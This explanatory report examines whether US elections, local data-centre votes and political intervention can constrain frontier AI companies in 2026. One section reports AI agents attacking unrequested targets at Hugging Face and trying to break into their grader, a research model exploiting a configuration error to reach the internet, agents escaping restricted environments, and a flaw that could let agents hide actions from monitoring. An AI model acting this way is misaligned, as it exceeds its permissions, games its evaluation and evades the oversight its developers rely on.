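# Can elections, economic collapse or political intervention constrain AI companies?

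## What would count as constraining AI companies

Frontier AI companies are the firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They sell chatbots, coding tools and, increasingly, agents, which are programs that work through long tasks on a computer without a person approving each step. Many people inside these firms expect the technology to become severely dangerous as it improves. Humans might lose control of a very capable system, or somebody might use one to make a biological weapon. Most of the harm would fall on people outside the company, and would come later than the profits.

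Voters, governments and investors can all change how a company behaves, but it is much less clear whether they can make an AI company deal with long-term risks it would otherwise neglect. The question had some urgency by December 2026, because a Democratic Congress was due to take office in January and AI shares were falling. The evidence is scattered across US elections and local votes, state and European laws, the actions of presidents, slumps in technology and finance, and the history of nuclear power.

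### Why companies might not do it by themselves

Suppose a company worth $500 billion can earn an extra $1 billion by releasing a model three months early, but the early release has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, five times the gain. But the company cannot lose more than the $500 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $500 million, and it still expects to profit from releasing early. Even if a court ordered it to compensate every victim, the court could collect only what the company owned.

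Competition is a further difficulty, even for managers who care a great deal about the damage. A company that waits three months may lose its customers to one that doesn't. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement of this worry called *Pacing the Frontier* (Fortune, 2026). The statement, reprinted in thezvi's newsletter post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes companies and countries as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". The acceleration is AI doing more and more of the research that produces better AI.

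The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but did not ask for the slowdown itself. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the request, and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki signed it. According to a rough count quoted by thezvi, which uses headcounts from LinkedIn, about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's signed, including many senior people. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about AI, thought the wording was far too soft for what many signatories privately fear.

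How companies respond to regulation should depend on which of the two problems is bigger. If they neglect long-term risks mainly because others would bear the harm, they should resist any rule that makes them stop, but if they do so mainly because of the race, they should welcome a rule that binds everyone at once. They may even need a government to impose it, since competition law generally forbids rivals to agree among themselves to hold back a product. One OpenAI signatory, Geoff Penington, mentioned antitrust as an obstacle to a coordinated slowdown.

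Competition might also push companies towards safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top" and gives an example from hiring. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, other companies become much more interested in the practice. That is plausible for practices that are cheap to copy, but the evidence is his own recollection. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices whether or not these were why they chose the company. The same review quotes Amodei as writing that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

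Karpf (2026) is harsher in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He agrees that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but notes that Amodei's company was winning that race and preparing to go public. He proposes regulation that changes which uses of the technology make money.

### How pressure reaches a company

An election can constrain an AI company only through a long series of steps. Voters choose legislators or a president, usually for reasons unrelated to AI. The winners then have to care enough about AI to spend time on it, agree on a law or an order, defend it in court and fund an agency to enforce it. A local vote on a data centre involves fewer steps, because the company does not build there if residents refuse permission. But that vote covers only the building, so the company can go on training and testing its models as before.

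Legislators can order companies to test their models or publish reports, and can fine those that don't. They can also change who pays when something goes wrong. Presidents, governors and regulators can act faster, through orders and investigations. They can also use government purchasing, by buying from a company or refusing to, though a government customer can ask for fewer safeguards as easily as for more. Threats count too, since a company may change its conduct to head off a law that never passes.

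An economic slump can affect AI companies without anyone deciding that they should change. Training a frontier model takes heavy capital spending, mainly on data centres and chips, and much of the money comes from investors who expect profits later. If investors stop expecting those profits, a company has less to spend on its next model. It also has less to spend on the staff who look for dangers in that model, who bring in little revenue. A slump may therefore slow a company down and also make it less careful.

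### Two theories of business power

Political scientists have argued for decades about when governments can make large companies act against their wishes. Charles Lindblom's *Politics and Markets* (1977) was pessimistic. In a market economy, everyone depends on private managers' decisions about what to build and how many people to hire. Officials can forbid a firm to do things but cannot order it to invest, and they tend to lose elections when jobs disappear. So they give business much of what it wants, even without lobbying. Lindblom's article "The Market as Prison" (1982) stresses that this happens automatically. When a government proposes a reform that threatens profits, managers put off investment to protect their own firms, without any conspiracy. Unemployment then rises, and officials drop the reform. Often officials foresee this and never propose the reform.

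If this holds for AI, governments will demand less of the companies as more of the country's growth comes to depend on data centres and chips. They will be most deferential in or just before a slump, when they badly want the investment to continue. But business does sometimes lose. David Vogel showed in *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989) that the political power of American companies rose and fell over the decades, which a constant dependence on investment cannot alone explain. Vogel still keeps part of Lindblom's explanation, because he argues that business is weakest when the public takes prosperity for granted.

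In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper examined how business influence is affected by salience, the attention voters pay to an issue when they decide how to vote. He studied the rules on company takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Few voters cared about these rules, so politicians had little to gain from learning the subject and left it to people who knew it, mostly managers and their lobbyists. The managers usually got the rules they preferred. Executive pay, however, made voters angry. Expertise and private access counted for less on that issue, and politicians could win votes by defying the managers.

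On this view, AI companies can be expected to win on issues that voters ignore but can lose on issues that voters notice. Voters mostly notice what they can see, such as an electricity bill or a lost job. But the rules that matter for the long-term risk of losing control of an AI system concern which tests a company runs, which results oblige it to stop, and who checks those results. Few people follow these details. Even after a public outcry produces a law, a few specialists may settle its substance months later, with the companies taking part and the public no longer paying attention.

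Culpepper and Lindblom both expect business to win on obscure technical rules. They disagree about issues that are well known and economically important. Culpepper gives a government a fair chance of beating the companies on these, while Lindblom would expect fear of losing investment to hold the government back. Neither theory explains much about companies that publicly ask for rules, as several AI companies did in 2026. If a government passes a rule the companies asked for, they have not lost, although the rule may still change how they behave.

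### Five questions for every case

A company is constrained when outside pressure makes it act differently than it otherwise would have. Five questions help distinguish a constraint from a coincidence or a show of remorse.

1. What did outsiders demand? If the demand was for cheaper electricity, a company can meet it in full and leave safety where it was. A slump makes no demand at all.
2. What did companies do differently? Delaying a model, admitting testers or withdrawing a product all count. An apology to a committee does not.
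3. Would they have done it anyway? This is usually the hardest one. Useful evidence includes plans announced before the pressure began, internal documents, and the behaviour of rivals whom the pressure did not reach.
4. Did the change concern long-term risks?
5. Did it last, once the official had left office or the newspapers had lost interest?

In an invented case, a state governor responds to an alarming news story by demanding that a company let outsiders test whether its next model could help people make biological weapons. The company apologises, publishes a forty-page safety report, releases the model two months late and hires a testing firm for a year. The apology embarrasses the company but changes nothing it does. The company had already promised its investors the report in the spring, and court papers later show that a late delivery of chips caused the delay. The governor probably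 did cause the testing contract, since rival companies in other states signed nothing similar, and the contract concerned a long-term risk. The company lets it lapse after the governor loses an election, so the governor made the company somewhat safer for a year.

### What companies do without compulsion

Answering the third question requires knowing how AI companies behave when nobody forces them. Their main voluntary measure is the safety framework, a company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. Anthropic adopted the first version of its framework in September 2023, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the earlier versions defined levels of capability and attached safeguards to each. In those versions, Anthropic also promised to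 "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models advanced faster than its safeguards, according to the original wording quoted by PC Gamer.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed the promise. Firstpost reported that the company told *Business Insider* it did so because of "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes its fuller argument that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. The new version relies on a roadmap of safety goals, regular risk reports with some outside review, and recommendations for the whole industry. The argument may well be right, but any company in a race could make it, and a promise that can be dropped for this reason offers little protection when people would most want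 it.

In July, a large group of agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he says similar, less severe incidents had happened elsewhere in the industry, including at Anthropic.

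In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models and set teams of agents to look for ways out of their restricted environments. The agents found several, which OpenAI says it closed. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began by the company's count. The pause led to repairs, but it is unclear how complete they were. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched the weaknesses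 affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

Amodei published his September essay between the July attack and that pause. He called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up, citing the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing role in building its own successors. He did not want training to stop. The first step of his plan was to embed outside evaluators with nearly the access of an employee, and Anthropic committed only to that step. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, with government help, and the third was to seek agreement with authoritarian governments.

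OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and also promised evaluators. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, whose company also builds frontier models, endorsed the call. He added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. A day before the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that Altman had told his staff he was open to slowing down but feared competitors would not coordinate, according to Devor's *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat*.

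By the end of November, these words could be compared with what Anthropic had done. It had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company also adopted a waiting period before it uses an advanced new model to help build the next one. Amodei recommends that a law set this period at 60 to 90 days at first. Anthropic chose 14 days, roughly a sixth to a quarter of that. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* attributes the gap to pressure from investors and rivals. The comparison is inexact because Anthropic may lengthen its period later, but it is about the closest available measure of how much weaker a limit is when a company acts alone.

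He also presents these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Thezvi judges that the evaluators have received less than the employee-like access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause when it proposed common limits for the industry on 30 November, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

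This sets a fairly high bar for answering yes to the third question. A government that ordered OpenAI or Anthropic to publish a safety framework, admit some outside evaluators or pause briefly after an escape would be ordering what they had already done. It could still constrain them by setting terms they have so far decided themselves, such as how long they pause, how much evaluators may see, and whether they can change their minds. It could also constrain companies that have done less voluntarily.

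## The 2026 US congressional elections

On 3 November 2026, Americans elected the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate, and Democrats won control of both chambers. The outgoing Republican majority had mostly promoted AI and declined to restrict it. Dozens of Democrats won after campaigning against the technology industry, and supporters of stricter rules had tens of millions of dollars to spend, some of it from inside the industry. Conditions will seldom be more favorable to supporters of regulation, which makes this a good test of whether an election can constrain AI companies.

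### Industry money on both sides

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, began in August 2025. Super PACs are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate that spending with candidates. Leading the Future supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its biggest donors.

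The network followed the model of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how the group collects a huge fund, uses it to punish candidates who favour rules the industry dislikes, and gives money to allies and possible allies in both parties. Much of the effect should come from money the group never spends, because a legislator who has watched a colleague lose may not propose a bill. Lindblom thought officials gave way to business even without being threatened, but Fairshake also threatened them.

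Public First, which supports tighter rules, launched a few months later to counter Leading the Future. Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic also gave millions to a nonprofit associated with it, on condition that none of the money went to elections. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, leads Public First with Chris Stewart, a Republican. Like Leading the Future, Public First has one arm for each party.

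AI industry money therefore funded both sides of the campaign. This roughly fits the two explanations for why companies neglect long-term risks, since one predicts that companies will resist rules and the other predicts that they will support them. The donors may have had other motives. For example, a law requiring what Anthropic already does voluntarily would cost Anthropic less than it would cost a competitor that does none of it.

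### The Bores primary

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on advanced AI. In June he ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent a little over $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge, using federal election filings, puts the two networks' spending on Bores at $21.3 million, about two-fifths of their spending on all the year's primaries.

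Bores came second, although nearly two-thirds of the money the two networks spent supported him. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) attributes his defeat to "Big Tech's coffers" but leaves out the larger sum spent on his side. The attacks may still have caused his defeat, since an attack can do more damage than an equal amount of praise can repair. Testing this would require tracking his support as the advertisements ran and estimating how many voters he would have reached without Public First.

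Leading the Future kept Bores, an author of an AI law, out of Congress, but Micah Lasher, who beat him, also campaigned on AI safety. That makes it even harder to call the result a victory for light regulation.

If the race was meant to frighten other legislators, it seems to have backfired. Bloomberg reported, in an article carried by NDTV Profit, that Leading the Future's prominent role in Bores's defeat mobilised AI safety advocates. Brockman had planned to give the group another $25 million but backed out after many OpenAI employees objected. Ron Conway, a venture capitalist and the group's only named Democratic funder, distanced himself from it in October and said he would not donate again. Bores started a new organisation to campaign on AI.

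Brockman's reversal is one of the few changes in the campaign that can be traced to a particular source of pressure, in this case staff. It came just after voters in the 12th district had delivered the result his group had spent money to achieve.

### What the money bought in November

According to Bloomberg, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future, which opposes strict AI rules, won their races (85 percent), as did 10 of the 17 backed by Public First (59 percent). Many of Leading the Future's candidates held safe seats and would have won without its support. Two of its races were still undecided when Bloomberg counted, including the Mississippi Senate race, where it supported the Republican Cindy Hyde-Smith. Scripps News' *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory* later named the Democrat Scott Colom as senator-elect there.

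White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, says the crypto groups give small sums to candidates who are about to win, to buy or reward loyalty and to improve their own win rates. A few days before the vote, Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance observers told him the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become.

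The large exception was the Senate race in South Carolina. Building the Future, a new super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future, spent $4.8 million in the final weeks supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a state that Donald Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. Carson of Public First took the result as proof that supporting data centres cannot help a candidate. But the super PAC spent the money because the seat was already in danger, so her loss does not show that the spending hurt her. Andrews also ran on protecting children online and keeping phones out of schools, which have little to do with advanced AI.

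Reports of how much the industry spent differ by a factor of five, mainly because they count different things.

| Total | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| About $250 million | White | Crypto and AI groups together, primaries and general election |
| About $117 million | Bloomberg, in NDTV Profit | Leading the Future (at least $54 million) and Public First (more than $63 million, by its own figures) |
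| $79 million | White's tracker, in Stan | AI super PACs only, in 68 House and Senate races |
| $50.7 million | Sledge | Leading the Future and Public First, primaries only |

Most of the $250 million came from crypto, not AI. State races account for some of the gap between $117 million and $79 million, including the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on Byron Donalds, the new governor of Florida. The rest may be costs that a group includes in its own total but that don't count as spending on particular congressional candidates. None of the four totals includes the more than $445 million that Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, spent on the election. He has many other interests, so it is hard to say how much of that money had anything to do with AI.

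The claim that technology money lost badly also mixes crypto money with AI money. Of the twelve competitive races that White could score on the morning after the vote, the side with crypto or AI money lost nine. The groups spent $74.7 million on losers and $28.3 million on winners. But more than $64 million of crypto money went into trying to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate. Without that race, the losing total falls to roughly $11 million. The AI groups mostly avoided close races, so they had little money at stake in them.

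It is also unclear what Leading the Future will get from its 41 winners. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails. Donalds backed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000 in support, is closer to the group's position and wants federal law to preserve American competitiveness. Even a few friendly members can help, though, because opponents can kill a bill by stopping it at any one stage.

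Public First elected fewer people, but some of them know AI policy very well. Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel wrote two of the most far-reaching state AI laws, in California and Colorado, and both will join the House. Culpepper's theory suggests their expertise matters, because they would not have to leave the details to the companies' specialists.

### Did voters punish the industry?

Many on the winning side said on election night that AI had affected the result. Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, called it an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". Miller and colleagues list winning Democrats who campaigned on anger about data centres, including Brown in Ohio, Rebecca Cooke in Wisconsin and Gina Hinojosa, the new governor of Texas. Greta Joynes, a Republican technology lobbyist, also thought her party's message on AI had put voters off.

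A list of winning Democrats reveals little about the effect of AI policy, because Democrats were winning almost everywhere. Comparing candidates of the same party who took different positions on AI would be more informative, and there is a little evidence of this kind. In *Fortune*'s tally of the closest races, reported by Stan, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. In Alabama, Rhett Marques lost in November after Public First, which wants stricter rules, had supported him in his primary. In Florida, the Democrat Jared Moskowitz held a closely contested seat after Leading the Future had supported him in his primary. These races are too few to settle the matter, but in them a candidate's party seems to have mattered more than which side of the AI dispute had paid for the advertisements.

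Survey researchers who polled 1,000 adults in August made a more careful case in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Among those who opposed data centres in their communities, 48 percent planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25 percent for the Republican. Democrats are more likely to oppose data centres in the first place, so the researchers adjusted for party, ideology and demographic characteristics, and still found a link.

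This supports the claim but cannot show the direction of cause and effect. Trump promoted data centres loudly, and told people who did not want one that they could live in "squalor". Somebody who had turned against him over prices or the war with Iran might have turned against data centres because he promoted them. The researchers say only that the industry's unpopularity "may have contributed" to Republican losses.

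Exit polls covered AI more directly, but the answers depend heavily on the wording of the questions. In NBC's poll, two-thirds of voters said that AI will harm society more than it will help, but this does not show whether anyone voted on the issue. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that over half of voters called AI data centres a major factor in their vote, although other issues mattered more. Most Republicans who opposed data centres still voted Republican.

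CNN's poll used the stronger word "crucial". According to Scripps News, fewer than three in ten people who voted for a Democratic House candidate called AI data centres crucial to their vote, even though 88 percent of these voters would oppose one in their community. In the same group, 62 percent called government corruption crucial, 59 percent the cost of living, and 28 percent immigration enforcement, which was about the same share as for data centres.

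CNN also asked voters to pick the country's top issue. In the early results reported in Blaze Media's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026), 39 percent chose the economy, 32 percent democracy and 14 percent immigration, and the rest chose health care, foreign policy or crime. AI was not among the choices, so the results don't measure how much voters care about it, though its omission suggests that the pollsters thought it less likely to matter than the issues they listed.

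Polls that did put AI on the list found it near the bottom. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) ranked it 30th of 40 issues in March, but noted that it was rising faster than any other issue the firm tracked. Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026) reports that a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, conducted for Bores's new organisation, ranked AI last of 13 issues. The organisation had good reason to want a higher ranking, which makes the result more credible. Half of the same voters said AI was moving too fast, so people can be unhappy about AI and still care more about other issues.

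So AI was probably a minor but growing issue for voters, and they cared more about data centres than about AI itself. In a CNBC poll quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), nearly 55 percent of Trump's MAGA supporters wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on rules, and 27 percent favoured a pause. Yet only 29 percent of these supporters would support a data centre within ten miles of home. Among all voters, 63 percent did not want one nearby.

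The parties' standing shows the same difference. In September, Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reported a New York Times/Siena poll in which voters trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats to handle AI. But Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centres in an exit poll of voters in battleground areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). The advocacy group Climate Power released the exit poll, so the exact margin should be treated with some caution, and opinion may have changed in the weeks between the two polls. Still, Scripps News reports that roughly half of Democratic House voters thought neither party could do better than the other on AI, so the party does not seem to have won them over on the subject.

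In the August survey, opponents of data centres explained their opposition in their own words. 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent the cost of utilities. Another 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. One respondent in this last group wanted AI "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment", which is fairly close to what people who worry about long-term risks want. The first three kinds of complaint are about the data centres themselves, and a company could address most of them by paying for its own electricity, using less water or building elsewhere.

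Fear of job losses does concern what AI can do, but a law that slowed layoffs or paid for retraining would not require a company to test whether its systems can escape human control. Some candidates raised that danger directly. Jon Ossoff, who won his Georgia Senate race easily, told supporters that technology billionaires were building bunkers while warning that AI "risks human extinction". His speech shows that a successful politician thinks this line helps him, or at least doesn't hurt him.

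The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found in June and July that 68 percent of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 58 percent of Republicans, up from 53 percent a few months earlier. But voters who want more regulation may be worried about power bills, chatbots used by children, jobs or a catastrophe, and Congress can address some of these concerns without addressing the others.

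The national mood explains most of the result. CBS News (2026) describes the election as a referendum on Trump, with voters unhappy about inflation, tariffs and the war. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) reports that most voters in a survey covering all 50 states were exhausted and exasperated by him. Among those who voted for Democratic House candidates, 98 percent disapproved of his presidency. It seems very likely that Democrats would have won at least the House even if AI had not been an issue. Anger about data centres probably added some votes, and may have added enough to decide a close race, but nobody has yet shown how many.

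Politicians may act on the stronger version of the story even if it is inaccurate. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Joe Biden, told Bloomberg that members of Congress will now be "much more frightened" of voters than of pro-AI money. Even if he is right, they may not constrain AI companies, because a member who is afraid of angry residents can vote for cheaper electricity and do nothing more.

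### What the new Congress can do

Two days after the vote, Chuck Schumer, who is expected to lead the Senate majority, named protecting consumers from the energy costs of data centres as one of his priorities. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report, lists broader plans to regulate the industry, including independent testing of advanced models and clearer rules on when a company is liable for harm its AI causes. Senator Bernie Sanders told McQue, in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*, that he wants to ban the development of superintelligent AI. Abdul El-Sayed, the new senator from Michigan, campaigned for an independent agency to police AI companies.

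Congress can investigate AI companies without passing a law. In October, while still in the minority, Representative Zoe Lofgren and other senior Democrats on House committees wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX. They asked about security practices and loss of control, including cases in which AI tools had taken actions their designers did not intend. A company can ignore a letter from the minority or reply vaguely, but from January Democrats will control the committees and can compel testimony. Casar wants AI executives to testify under oath, and Senator Ed Markey has promised the companies a very large number of subpoenas.

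Hearings can bring out internal documents that show what a company knew about a danger and when, but they can also produce little more than apologies. Under the third of the five questions, a hearing would count for a good deal if the committee learned of an incident that a company had not disclosed, and for very little if a chief executive only repeated a published policy.

The FRONTIER Act is the bill that comes closest to addressing the long-term risks. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the summer with the Republican Jay Obernolte, and it set safety and transparency requirements. On 1 December, Trahan described a stronger version in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026). Under this version, outside evaluators would get embedded access to the largest AI companies, and developers would have to report near misses as well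 as serious incidents. The government could order specific corrections, or pause a model, if a developer failed to deal adequately with a catastrophic risk.

Some of this would only require OpenAI and Anthropic to do what they have already promised, but a law could also specify how much evaluators can see and bind companies that have promised nothing. Mandatory reports of near misses would give companies less choice about which embarrassing events to reveal. The power to pause a model goes furthest, because a developer can currently continue if it finds its own safeguards good enough. Much would depend on who judges whether a risk has been dealt with "adequately", and whether that office has staff who can challenge a company's engineers.

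Trahan calls concern about catastrophic risk an "emerging bipartisan consensus", and Obernolte's name on the original bill partly supports that claim. Republicans who could accept transparency rules are less certain to accept a power to stop a product.

Most bills require 60 of 100 votes in the Senate to end debate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election. If Trump vetoes a bill, Congress can override him only with two-thirds of each chamber, which means 67 senators and 290 representatives when everyone votes. ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) showed Democrats with 54 Senate seats and Republicans with 44 on the morning after the vote, with two undecided. Democrats then won Mississippi, giving them at least 55. If all Democrats voted together, they would need about five Republican senators to end debate and about a dozen to override a veto.

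Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules, arguing that they would slow the United States in its race with China. Sanders thinks Trump might be persuaded, since "he changes his mind every day". Republican senators could also force a decision, but the exit polls give them little reason to. Most Republican voters say the government has done too little about AI, yet even the Republicans who opposed data centres mostly voted for the party.

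Another route is to attach AI rules to a bill that Congress has to pass every year, such as the one that authorises military programmes. The president would then have to reject the whole bill to stop one part of it. Ed Mills, who follows Washington for the investment bank Raymond James, mentioned this option to Reuters and said the chance of legislation was "much higher than people anticipate". He also thought a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition. But such a bill still needs 60 votes in the Senate, and opponents can use the same route. Trahan recalls that the White House tried to add its own AI measure to a defence bill and failed. Negotiation may well narrow any proposal, and a short clause on testing would be easier to include than a new power to pause models.

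### What companies have changed so far

The companies' conduct has changed most clearly in their political spending. Brockman cancelled his second gift, and Leading the Future retreated to safe seats. In October OpenAI's Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. These changes came before the vote, mostly in response to the Bores primary and bad opinion polls. They may make it easier for Congress to act later, but they have not themselves made any AI model safer.

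It is hard to find a safety measure that the election caused. Anthropic's delay to its next training run and OpenAI's 30 November proposal for common limits both became public within weeks of the result, and the prospect of a Democratic Congress may have affected their timing. But both companies had been arguing for a slower pace since September, before the election. The evidence for the election's influence would be much stronger if a rival had ignored the subject until November and then adopted the same measures.

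Investors reacted faster than the companies did. Technology shares fell sharply two days after the vote, partly because investors feared Congress would slow AI development. A company might respond by spending more on safety to avoid a harsh law, or by releasing products sooner to reassure its shareholders. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million.

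## Local votes and moratoriums on data centres

Frontier AI companies train and run their models in data centres, which need land, water and a great deal of electricity. A city council can block a data centre in one evening, whereas Congress may take years to pass an AI law. In February 2026, the council of New Brunswick, New Jersey, voted unanimously to rule out a data centre less than two weeks after the plan became public. Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026) describes more than 300 people crowding into a room meant for 80.

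### Permits, power and prices

A developer needs land where local zoning permits a data centre. If the land is zoned for farms or houses, the council has to rezone it, and in some places residents can then force a public vote on the rezoning. The developer usually needs a grid connection too, and state regulators often set its electricity rates. Many developers also ask for a tax break. Voters elect the councillors who make some of these decisions and, in a few states, the regulators.

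Regulators can change who pays for a data centre without stopping it. Ohio's utility regulator approved special terms for data centres that draw 25 megawatts or more, roughly the average use of 20,000 American homes. According to the Ohio State University Farm Office, these data centres must pay for at least 85 percent of the power they commit to, even if they use less. This protects households from paying for power lines and plants that a data centre asked for and then didn't need.

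Georgia's voters elect the five members of the Public Service Commission, which sets electricity rates and approves new power plants. In November 2025, the Democrats Alicia Johnson and Peter Hubbard campaigned against rising bills and beat two sitting Republican commissioners, each winning more than 60 percent of the vote. No Democrat had won a statewide election for a state office in Georgia since 2006.

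In December, while the defeated members were still in office, the commission approved about 10,000 megawatts of new capacity for the utility Georgia Power, mainly to supply data centres. Republicans kept three of the five seats. In the first half of 2026, Atlanta overtook Northern Virginia in data-centre construction, according to figures from the property firm CBRE (Vincent, 2026). The election did not stop construction, though the new members may still influence electricity rates.

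### How residents stopped a project in Menomonie

A $1.6 billion data centre project in Menomonie, a Wisconsin city of about 17,000 people, had progressed far before most residents heard of it. According to UA.News' *Menomonie, US, suspends $1.6 billion data center project*, which summarises Guardian reporting, two city officials signed non-disclosure agreements in February 2024 with Balloonist LLC, a company registered in Delaware. Two months later the council widened its legal definition of warehousing to include storing and processing digital data, which cleared the way for a data centre. It is unclear whether the councillors knew about the project when they voted.

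In March 2025 the council met in private and approved a preliminary agreement under which Balloonist would pay up to $200,000 for site studies. Most councillors did not know which technology company was paying for the construction. Residents learned of the project that summer, when the council publicly discussed the 320-acre site. They worried about noise, the power grid and their wells. Balloonist's consultants promised 50 to 75 permanent jobs and offered to pay for grid and water upgrades, but the protests grew.

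The mayor, Randy Knaak, then sent word to the developer that the project did not suit the city. In January the council repealed its new definition of warehousing and wrote separate zoning rules for data centres, so Balloonist would have to apply again. The project is officially on hold.

The residents almost certainly caused this, since the city had been helping the developer until they objected. But they could not stop the unnamed technology company behind the project from building in another town. A later council could also change the zoning rules again. Campaigners elsewhere have tried to prevent such reversals by asking voters to approve limits on data centres, often as city charter amendments, which a council usually cannot repeal by itself.

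### The November ballot measures

Trahan says voters in 10 states decided more than 40 local measures on data centres on 3 November 2026, and chose limits in all but one. Bonatesta's independent count for the election reference site Ballotpedia, *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026), lists 41 measures, of which the side wanting limits won 40. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement for large developments.

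The limits varied. Sunbury, Ohio, a city of fewer than 9,000 people, banned data centres larger than 25 megawatts with 79 percent of the vote. Amazon had planned to start building a $2 billion data centre there in 2028, according to Alaska Native News' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*. Grove City, also in Ohio, now requires a citywide vote on any development that covers 50 acres, draws more than 20 megawatts or uses more than 500,000 gallons of water a day. That measure passed with 54.6 percent, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). In the village of Perry, 87 percent voted to require developers seeking tax breaks to post a bond backing their promises about jobs and tax revenue.

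The 40 wins out of 41 were less sweeping than they sound, because nine were in non-binding advisory votes and four concerned parcels of land for a single project in Wilmington, Ohio. Few people took part. *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*, by Slade, Stockton and colleagues, counts 265,967 votes in total, 77 percent of them for restrictions, across a slightly longer list of measures.

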